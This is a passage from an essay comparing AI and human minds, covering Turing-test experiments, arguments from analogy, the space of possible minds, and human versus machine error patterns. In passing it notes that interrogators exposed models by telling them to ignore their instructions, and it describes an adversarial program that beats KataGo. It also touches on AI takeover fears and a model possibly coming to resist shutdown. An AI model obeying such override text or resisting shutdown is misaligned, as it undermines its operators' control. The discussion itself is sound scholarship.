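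Such a machine would have a good answer to everything, including puns, but a programmer would have thought of every pun in advance. Block concluded that two systems could respond identically to anything we might say, yet differ in intelligence because of how they produced their responses. He compared the machine to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

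Block thought that intelligence was possible without human methods. He imagined Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work very differently from ours. Block wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent. So his argument rules out one way of producing sensible conversation but leaves many others open, and most of those may be nothing like ours.

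An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself gave rough figures. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He mentioned a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. On the same figures, if the interrogator makes fifty remarks, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

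Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. Even an imaginary machine that converses sensibly without intelligence refutes that definition. One could amend the definition to require that the machine avoid an explosive search through possibilities. But that is a condition on what happens inside the machine, and Block pointed out that anyone who adopts it has accepted his main point, that intelligence depends on internal processes.

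This seems right for definitions, but size matters a great deal for a real machine. A language model has billions or perhaps trillions of weights, far too few to store a reply for every possible conversation. If it handles a long and unpredictable one, it must be working out at least some of its replies, though we still learn very little about how it does so.

Short conversations are easier to fake, and Block suggested doing so by combining a modest store of replies with the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words, so a remark about your father may get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The human players might not set a high standard either, since Block expected many of them to get bored, stop listening or complain about how long the test was taking.

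### The observer's part

Block treated the game as a test of the machine's behaviour. Diane Proudfoot thinks this misreads Turing. She relies on his 1948 report, in which he called intelligence an emotional concept and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

On this view, Proudfoot says, intelligence is like colour. Some philosophers hold that what makes a tomato red is, roughly, that it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. She takes Turing to hold, similarly, that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restrictions on the topic.

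Her reading explains some otherwise puzzling features of the game. If Turing had been interested only in the machine's behaviour, he could have set it some problems, with no rival player and no deception. Instead, he asked how often the interrogator would go wrong. The rival also guards against gullibility, because an interrogator who sees a mind behind any typed sentence will see one behind both players. Other scholars think Turing was only warning against prejudice when he called intelligence emotional, and his remarks are brief enough that this reading is also reasonable.

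If Proudfoot is right, the interrogator's response is part of what makes it correct to call a machine intelligent, so a pass is more than evidence of some hidden property that the machine might lack. Block's machine is then no counterexample, because it couldn't exist in the actual world. But a pass would still not show that a machine thinks as we do. Two players can seem equally intelligent although they reach their replies quite differently, just as two paints can look the same red although they reflect different mixtures of light.

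Her reading also depends on interrogators choosing the player who seems intelligent, but the game asks them to choose the one who seems human. Turing could expect seeming intelligent and seeming human to go together, but in recent tests they have not.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes an early study in which people chatted online with a single partner and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games when it was given the best set of instructions, or prompt. They judged real people to be human in 66 per cent. However, an interrogator with only one partner has nobody to compare it with, and can decide without much thought that everyone is human.

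In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) therefore used three players, as Turing had. The interrogator messaged a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Random guessing would give the machine a 50 per cent win rate. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness.

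The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human.

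| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The interrogators asked few questions of the kind Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them, but they rarely did either. They mostly based their verdicts on style and the flow of the conversation, by their own account. Some of their most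 accurate verdicts judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know.

Five minutes is short, and the median game contained only eight messages, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose it over the real person 59 per cent of the time, only marginally better than chance. Llama won 56 per cent of its games and ELIZA 17 per cent.

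Other versions of the game have given more mixed results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with one partner. Players paired with a machine recognized it as one 60 per cent of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and the models only sometimes passed for human. None of these studies used expert interrogators who had hours to ask questions. Fifteen minutes with a member of the public is a much easier test than the one Turing thought was far off in 1952, in which no questions were barred.

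### What the winners had in common with people

The experiments are good evidence that language models can give humanlike answers in short conversations between strangers. But a perfect imitation of the human players would have won only half its games, and GPT-4.5 won nearly three quarters. Its replies must therefore have differed from theirs in ways that interrogators took as signs of humanity.

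Jones and Bergen explain this by saying the game measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or clashes with their idea of an AI. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen doubt that superficial tricks could explain the wins, since the machine had to beat real people. But I expect a good trick to beat people who haven't been told about it. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether the human players would have done as well if asked to play a slangy nineteen-year-old.

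The scores are an even poorer guide to the steps behind the answers. ELIZA and GPT-4o did about equally badly, although ELIZA follows a short list of keyword rules and GPT-4o is an enormous neural network. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona prompt as without it, although its weights were the same. Most people wouldn't need that page of instructions to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do it.

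We learn least of all about motives. The models tried to seem human because they were prompted to, while the undergraduates took part for course credit. If GPT-4.5 professed an interest in internet culture, it was playing the character it had been given, so what it said is poor evidence of what it wants.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2027) argues that Turing set AI on the wrong path by supposing that intelligence doesn't need a body. His argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. It includes common sense, practical skills, feelings and culture. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Denning reasons that machines can't acquire tacit knowledge because computers can work only on what somebody has encoded, and tacit knowledge can't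 be encoded.

His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes his prediction that larger language models will not acquire culture or achieve the aim of the Turing test, which he describes as "machine thought indistinguishable from human thought". If he means that people will be able to tell the difference in conversation, the experiments are already evidence against his prediction. The San Diego undergraduates could ask about campus slang and lunch spots, and they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students most of the time, although its prompt included some local information. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a small three-party test in Finnish that 36 people completed.

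Denning may instead mean that machines will think differently from humans, however well they converse. His claim would then be about the steps a machine takes in thinking, and no number of wins in the imitation game could refute it. A column in Communications of the ACM makes much the same case from tacit knowledge, while accepting that some models can pass the test.

The argument for the claim has a gap, however, because people can leave traces of tacit knowledge in their writing without being able to state it. Denning reasons that people can't write about such knowledge, so a machine is unlikely to infer it from text. Few of the people who wrote the web pages Turney searched could have explained what makes a good name for a teddy bear, yet he recovered something of their taste by counting words. Denning's main historical example is Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense facts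 over forty years without making expert systems into experts. Its staff had to state those facts one by one, which training a language model doesn't require.

Recent mathematics also poses a problem for his view. Mathematicians spend years acquiring a sense of which approaches to a problem are promising, and this sense is a typical piece of tacit knowledge. Claude nevertheless helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either it has something that serves the same purpose as that sense, or it could contribute to the proof without one.

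Denning's violin example is more convincing. A typed conversation can't test bowing technique, and a model that writes well about playing the violin may be unable to play one. He also expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people can't read, leaving humans and machines as "aliens across an uncrossable divide". That could be true even of a machine that always passes for human. But Denning admits that how people hold tacit knowledge is largely a mystery, so it is hard to say how different a machine's would be from ours.

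## When does one likeness to humans justify expecting another?

We know little about what happens inside either a language model or a person, so most guesses about how a thinking machine works start from its visible similarities to us. These guesses are arguments from analogy, in which we notice that two things are alike in some respects and conclude that a further feature of one is probably shared by the other.

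In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that there might be life on other planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they have living creatures too.

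The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument from analogy. The known likenesses between two things are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is made up of properties of the first thing that nobody has yet checked in the second. If we compare a person with a language model, fluent English belongs to the positive analogy and having a body belongs to the negative. Human reasoning steps and motives are still largely in the neutral analogy.

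Counting the likenesses between two things is not enough to justify expecting another, because many likenesses are irrelevant. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of lines. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect the same of congruent lines.

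### Hesse's test

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, asked in the 1960s how the known likenesses are connected to the one we want to infer. The argument is strong, she wrote, if they are causally related to it in a favourable way, and weak or worthless if the known differences tend to prevent it. She added that the two things must not differ in anything essential to the comparison. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. But a fluid keeps its quantity as it flows, and heat does not, since engines turn it into work. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once people knew this.

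The causal link can be indirect. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms when he saw that one of them made mice hold their tails in an S shape, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that the drug might also dull pain as morphine does, and it did. The drug's action on the nervous system causes both effects, though the bent tail itself doesn't relieve pain.

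Critics have found Hesse's test too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and the power to kill animals. He inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and this attraction, but the argument was still good, and he ended it by asking for the experiment to be done.

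The test may also be too lenient. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton gives the example of whales, which resemble fish in many ways. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales don't have them. Norton concludes that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that each good one depends on a particular fact about the two things compared. For whales, the relevant fact is that their ancestors were land mammals with lungs.

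I think Norton is right that Hesse's test can't be applied mechanically, but we can still use it to decide what to ask. We need to know what produces a feature in people, whether the machine has that cause or a substitute for it, and whether anything about the machine would prevent the feature.

### Grammar and hunger

People who write fluent English know its grammar, at least in the sense that they can put the right verb form into a sentence nobody has written before. They are fluent partly because they know this. A language model needs something that serves the same function, because it couldn't store every sentence it might have to write. It had no childhood and has no tongue, but neither is obviously needed to match verbs to subjects. Fluent text is therefore strong evidence of grammatical knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the model applies this knowledge by the steps people use.

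A language model's fluent English gives us hardly any reason to expect it to get hungry, even though every human writer does. Hunger comes from having a body that needs food, which the model lacks. It doesn't depend on language, since babies are hungry long before they can talk, and a stroke can take away people's speech without taking away their appetite. Fluency doesn't depend on hunger either, since people can still write well when they have just eaten.

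A model may still write "I'm starving". People often write this, and a model trained to predict their words will have learnt when they do. That training explains the sentence well enough without supposing that the model is hungry. An engineer could build a machine with a state somewhat like hunger, such as a robot that stops work to look for a charger when its battery runs low. The evidence for that state would be the battery gauge and the trips to the charger, and it would be just as good if the robot couldn't talk.

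Whether a model wishes for approval is harder to judge. In people, this wish presumably comes largely from growing up in families and groups, which a model has not done. But during post-training, developers reward a model for replies that human judges approve of, and this might produce something similar. The details of training are therefore much better evidence on this question than fluent text, which is weak evidence on its own.

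### Seeing too much

Inferring hunger from a machine's fluent text is an error of anthropomorphism. When language triggers this error, Freire and colleagues call it "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive sentences give us the impression of a mind behind them, and that impression may persist even when we know they come from a computer.

Freire and colleagues also describe an evolutionary explanation from the psychologist Justin Barrett. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal, so people who were too quick to see agents around them would have tended to survive. The explanation is plausible, though hard to test. If it is right, our impressions of agency will often be wrong, usually because we see an agent where there is none.

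Psychologists who study these impressions often distinguish agency, which includes planning and communicating, from experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. When a system plans well, that is evidence of agency, but Freire and colleagues stress that it is not automatically evidence of experience.

### Seeing too little

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, examine the opposite error. They start from psychologists' distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a system's capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. A student can pass an exam by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject and fail out of nerves.

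Researchers who test language models are quick to suspect that a model scored well without having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf complain that these researchers hardly ever consider that a model may have the ability and still score badly. The two call this error auxiliary oversight, because it ignores some auxiliary factor that caused the failure.

One way to test a model's grammar, for example, is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask it to reply with 1 or 2 to indicate the better sentence. Another is to compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that the probabilities often gave better results than the questions. A model can therefore give the correct sentence a higher probability and still choose the wrong one when asked, because answering the question takes an extra skill.

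Comparisons can also mislead when people and models are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at choosing verbs in sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "the keys that the boys by the gate dropped are rusty". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

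A model may also need more time. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher, with no extra training in between.

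These examples could be used to excuse any failure. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this reply. They note that people must also keep track of positions, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

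An excuse of this kind is reasonable only if the extra demand is separate from the ability in question and causes the failure. The best evidence is that the model succeeds without the demand. Even then, a user who needs the job done today may not care much about an ability that appears only under ideal conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. Suppose a network learns a general method of addition that no human uses. They argue that this network can add, because its method works on new sums, whereas a network that had only memorized a long list of sums could not add. Block made much the same point with his Martians.

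People who see too much in a machine and people who see too little may both assume that real ability has to be human ability. Some then conclude that a capable machine must be like us, and others that a machine unlike us can't really be capable. Both conclusions are wrong if a network can add by a method that is strange to us.

### Morgan's canon

Students of animal behaviour were having a similar argument in 1894, when the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down the rule now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by sticking his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch. A visitor who had not seen Tony learn might have thought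 that he understood latches.

Critics object that Morgan's canon guards against anthropomorphism by encouraging the opposite mistake. Denying an animal a faculty it has is as inaccurate as granting it one it lacks. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably similar too, since the species may well have inherited them from a common ancestor. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Millière and Rathkopf quote, thought that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Morgan later explained that he didn't mean to rule out a higher faculty if there was independent evidence that the animal had it.

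De Waal's argument fits Hesse's test well, because common ancestry is the kind of causal link she asked for. We can be confident that a chimpanzee gets hungry, even though it never says so, because it inherited much the same digestive system as we did. A language model shares no ancestry with us, so if it resembles us, the explanation must lie in human text, in training or in the demands of the task.

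The canon is also hard to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear what counts as a lower explanation. The philosopher Robert Long points out, in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, that the seemingly lower explanation "it only predicts the next word" could be given for anything a language model does. It can't explain why GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English while GPT-5 is a competent programmer. Morgan's explanation of Tony was much better, because it predicted that the dog would learn slowly and fumble along the way.

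The philosopher Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to tests of grammar. A researcher may expect a model to get nearly every sentence right before crediting it with human-like competence, yet dismiss people's mistakes as performance errors. To be fair to the model, the researcher has to count people's mistakes too, and test the model and people under matched conditions.

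### From language models back to people

The analogy can also run in the other direction. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) describes the inference that if language models can speak like humans, perhaps humans think like language models. He calls the resulting belief LLMorphism and considers it a bias.

Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People may notice that a model's language resembles ours and assume that we work like it in other ways too. They may also pick up the vocabulary used to describe models, and begin to say that a forgetful person is hallucinating or that a child needs better training data. People have borrowed metaphors for the mind from earlier technologies too, including hydraulics, machinery and computers.

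Capraro objects that the inference isn't logically valid, because similar language doesn't entail similar thinking. That is true, but no argument from analogy is logically valid. The better objection is that this analogy is weak. Training on an enormous amount of text can produce fluent language, but children become fluent with far less, while also handling things, wanting things and living with other people. Since fluency can come from such different histories, it tells us little about whether the process is the same.

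Long has noticed defenders of language models making the reverse inference. When a critic says that a model only predicts the next token, they reply that perhaps humans do too. Long accepts that people predict a great deal, and that some theories explain nearly all mental activity in terms of prediction. But on those theories the brain predicts movements, sensations and the state of the body, such as its temperature or its need for food, which is a different task from predicting the next word in a text.

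Capraro accepts that people, like language models, predict, imitate and recombine what they have learnt, and that a model might suggest a good hypothesis about how they do it. But he worries about treating these partial likenesses as a general account of human thought. A doctor who did so might focus too much on what patients say and miss how ill they look. Capraro presents this as a hypothesis, and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has.

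### The space of possible minds

All these comparisons use the human mind as the reference point. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a wider view in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He observed that minds plainly come in more than one sort, in a passage quoted in Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022). According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and then explain it by how they work. He expected many breaks between one sort of mind and another, rather than a smooth scale or a single line separating things with minds from things without.

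In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) takes up Sloman's phrase and includes in that space animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that somebody might build. He is especially interested in traits that occur together in humans but might not in a machine. For example, he can imagine an AI that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and can't suffer. This possibility is a reason to be careful with analogies to humans. Two traits may always go together in people because one causes the other, or only because every person we have met is built in much the same way.

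Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, draws the space of possible minds as a map. Humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner, and minds quite unlike ours fill most of the rest. On a podcast in 2023, he compared humans to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine, painted slightly different colours.

Yudkowsky originally used the map to warn against generalizing about all minds. A trillion binary digits can specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion designs. If even a small share of these are minds, a claim that all minds do something has an enormous number of chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has just as many chances to be true. So we shouldn't say that every thinking machine would want company, or that none would.

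This is a good warning, but it is only about what could exist, so it doesn't imply that a machine which thinks as we do would be an extraordinary coincidence. Nearly all postcards are readable, even though nearly every possible string of a hundred letters is gibberish, because their writers don't choose letters at random.

Even if the space of possible minds is huge, the minds in it could think alike in almost every way. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with one that has a favourite number, then repeatedly copying it and adding one to the number. The proof works if a single new fact makes a new mind, but it would hold even if all the minds were copies of one person, differing only in their favourite number.

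It also matters how one measures the space. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* explains this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in probability. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is how likely a randomly drawn chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick the chord's two ends at random. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle opposite, so the answer is 1/3.
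- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. It has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

None of these answers is wrong, because "at random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to pick the chord. "A random mind" has the same problem. We might pick a random computer program, a random setting of a neural network's weights or a random goal, and each method could give a different share of humanlike minds.

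One reader of the essay replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any measure, unless one put in a lot of very specific information. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, and it presumably holds for humanlike minds too. The essay's author also accepts that counting gives some evidence, but answers with an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Yet clever land animals usually have legs, because evolution doesn't sample DNA at random. Pretraining does put in a lot of specific information about humans, in the form of an enormous amount of their writing.

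The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Using it to predict which goals machines will have leaves out the same step. In both cases, we need to know how developers and training select among the possibilities.

### What developers and training select

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the minds we could build soon come from a small region of the space of possible minds. He pictures them on many thin strands separated by large empty gaps, rather than spread through a vast sphere. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network has nearly 30 million. He also argues that brains and successful AI systems learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction with a little reward,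 although most of the systems' developers weren't trying to copy the brain.

This is a much better kind of argument than counting, because it is about the process that produces the machines. But the classifier shows at most that a few adjustments can be enough to train one network, not that the result resembles a person. Even if training can reach only a narrow range of networks, some of them may be very unlike us. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks come to represent the world as brains do.

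Pope's strongest point is that developers train their models mostly on human text, and a model that predicts this text well has to pick up what people know, how they argue and where they go wrong. When predicting a young child's homework, it should give some probability to the answer 75 for 47 plus 38, because children sometimes forget to carry. But it also has to predict the teacher's correction, a physicist's lecture and a quarrel between strangers, and no human has had to learn to predict what everyone else would say or write. Training on human text therefore makes a model's answers more like human answers in general, without making the model much like any one person.

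Human teachers push in the same direction, because the people who judge a model's replies tend to prefer ones they can follow. Developers are also unlikely to sell an assistant that customers can't understand. But this pressure applies only to what the judges can see, so two models that give the same helpful reply get the same reward, however differently they arrived at it.

People and machines also have to deal with the same world. A bridge has to carry its traffic whether a person or a machine designed it, and a sum has the same correct answer whoever adds it up. Such shared demands can produce real likenesses, but often only in some respects. Whales and fish, for example, both evolved much the same streamlined shape for moving through water, but whales still breathe with lungs.

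Other pressures make machines think less like us. Computer chips switch far faster than nerve cells and don't get bored, so a machine can check thousands of cases where a person would look for a shortcut. Newman's machine with the railway timetable worked this way. Memory differs too. A lawyer remembers the gist of a long contract for years but has to look up the wording. A model can have the exact words available while it works on the contract, then begin the next conversation with no trace of it unless developers have given it a way to keep notes.

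Long adds that developers can pause, restart and copy a language model. A model may still come to avoid being switched off, but we can't assume it will do so for the same reasons as a creature with only one body.

Training objectives matter most where they do not reward imitation. When Pope wrote, developers used rewards mainly to make models more helpful and agreeable to people. They now also train models heavily on tasks that a program can mark. If a method that no human would try earns more reward on such a task, training will favour it.

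These pressures act at the same time, and listing them isn't enough to work out their combined effect. Long recommends looking closely at the mistakes language models make. He argues that it isn't enough to say people make mistakes too, because the patterns may differ. As Marr noted, different methods tend to fail in different ways.

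## Do machines make the mistakes that humans make?

Mistakes usually reveal more about a method than correct answers do, but they can also mislead. If two pupils give the same bizarre wrong answer to a sum, they may have used the same faulty method, or one may have copied the other. Similarly, language models have trained on a vast number of human mistakes, and may repeat one without having gone wrong in the way a person did.

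### Error consistency

Two systems can make equally many mistakes in completely different places, so it isn't enough to compare their scores. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether people and machines go wrong on the same questions, using a quantity they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated.

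Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 200 questions, and the person gets 80 per cent right and the machine 90 per cent. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 174 questions, the observed agreement is 0.87, and κ is (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.5. The person then missed 17 of the 20 questions the machine missed, compared with about 4 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means perfect overlap. The highest κ this pair could reach is about 0.62, because the person makes more mistakes than the machine.

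Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen standard image-recognition networks. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Ordinary photographs produced too few mistakes to compare, so the researchers used silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed fairly well with one another about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But on the line drawings and the mixed pictures, people and networks agreed only about as much as chance would predict (κ was close to zero). In 2021 the same group reported that networks trained on far larger collections of images were often more consistent with people, but that a substantial gap remained.

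Geirhos and colleagues go slightly too far in calling shared errors a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for a shared strategy. Two children who both add in columns, and who slip at random when they are tired, will get different sums wrong, so their κ will be near zero although they use the same method. This objection doesn't apply to the pictures, because people's errors on them were consistent with one another and so were not just random slips. κ also doesn't measure which wrong answer each system gave. If one child says that 47 plus 38 is 75 and another says 86, this counts as a shared error, although only the first forgot to carry.

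### Oaks and cabbages

Psychologists have known for decades that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many people would accept the argument that all oaks have leaves and all trees have leaves, so all oaks are trees, because the conclusion is true. Replacing "trees" with "cabbages" makes the flaw obvious, although the form of the argument is the same.

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same tendency in language models, which reasoned more accurately when the logical answer matched common belief. The researchers also tested the models on a well-known puzzle about cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D has a 3 on its back. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but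 many people choose the D and the 3. People tend to do better when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

Early models also made other well-known human mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p. In 2023 Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave language models newly written problems of this type. As models grew larger, they gave the tempting wrong answer more often, until ChatGPT, which mostly got the problems right.

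Human-like biases seem to have generally faded in newer models that had gone through more post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that found this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They also tested models on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants, and measured the probability each model assigned to the response the participant actually made. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the assistant that developers had made from it. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but the gap between base model and assistant widened. For the Qwen family of models, it grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.16 over four generations, which is still a small effect, though a very consistent one.

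The gap was largest for reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human reasoning errors from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that assistants are just less random than people. If that were the only cause of the gap, an assistant's single best guess about a participant would be right at least as often as the base model's, but it was right less often.

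Predicting a mistake is different from making one. A teacher can predict that a pupil will answer "10p" without being tempted to give that answer. For a base model the two are nearly the same, because it writes by drawing words from its own predictions. If it predicts that the next words on the page are "10p", it will probably write them. So the human-like errors of early models may have been copied, at least in part. Dasgupta's experiments can't rule this out. Whatever the cause, developers later removed most of these errors by changing the training, so the errors were not an unavoidable part of how such networks reason.

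Telling a model whom to imitate doesn't restore the human pattern. Binz's group described each participant to the models using details such as age, nationality and education, and the predictions hardly changed. A persona may help a model pass for a person in conversation, as it did for GPT-4.5, without helping it predict what a particular person will do.

### Ciphers, Go and shuffled letters

Other mistakes look strange from the start. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do best when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It also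 did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts that need the same procedure.

A patient person who knows how to shift letters can decode an odd sentence nearly as well as an ordinary one, although being able to guess the end of a likely sentence helps. In 2024 McCoy's group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It handled rare versions of tasks far better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the letter-shifting cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least. It also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was improbable.

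A program with no human text in its training can have odd weaknesses too. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human and learnt mainly by playing against itself. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to train a second program to beat it. The second program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it. It won because KataGo misjudges large rings of stones. It got KataGo to surround a small group, then surrounded the ring that KataGo had built, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learnt the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

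KataGo had presumably met few such rings while playing itself, so it had little chance to learn how to handle them. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024, including training KataGo on these positions, but newly trained attackers still won, mostly with new versions of the ring. Human experts have blind spots too, but a Go player who loses to this trick once will usually see it coming next time. KataGo doesn't learn from the loss because its weights don't change between games.

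Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter problems with a shuffled alphabet. In the ordinary alphabet, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. People did well when the order of the letters changed and GPT models did not, though the extra counting may explain the models' difficulty. In a later study, Lewis and Mitchell also used analogies between short stories. In that task, the order of the possible answers affected the GPT models' choices but not people's, a difference that counting can't explain.

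### Sixteen right answers in a row

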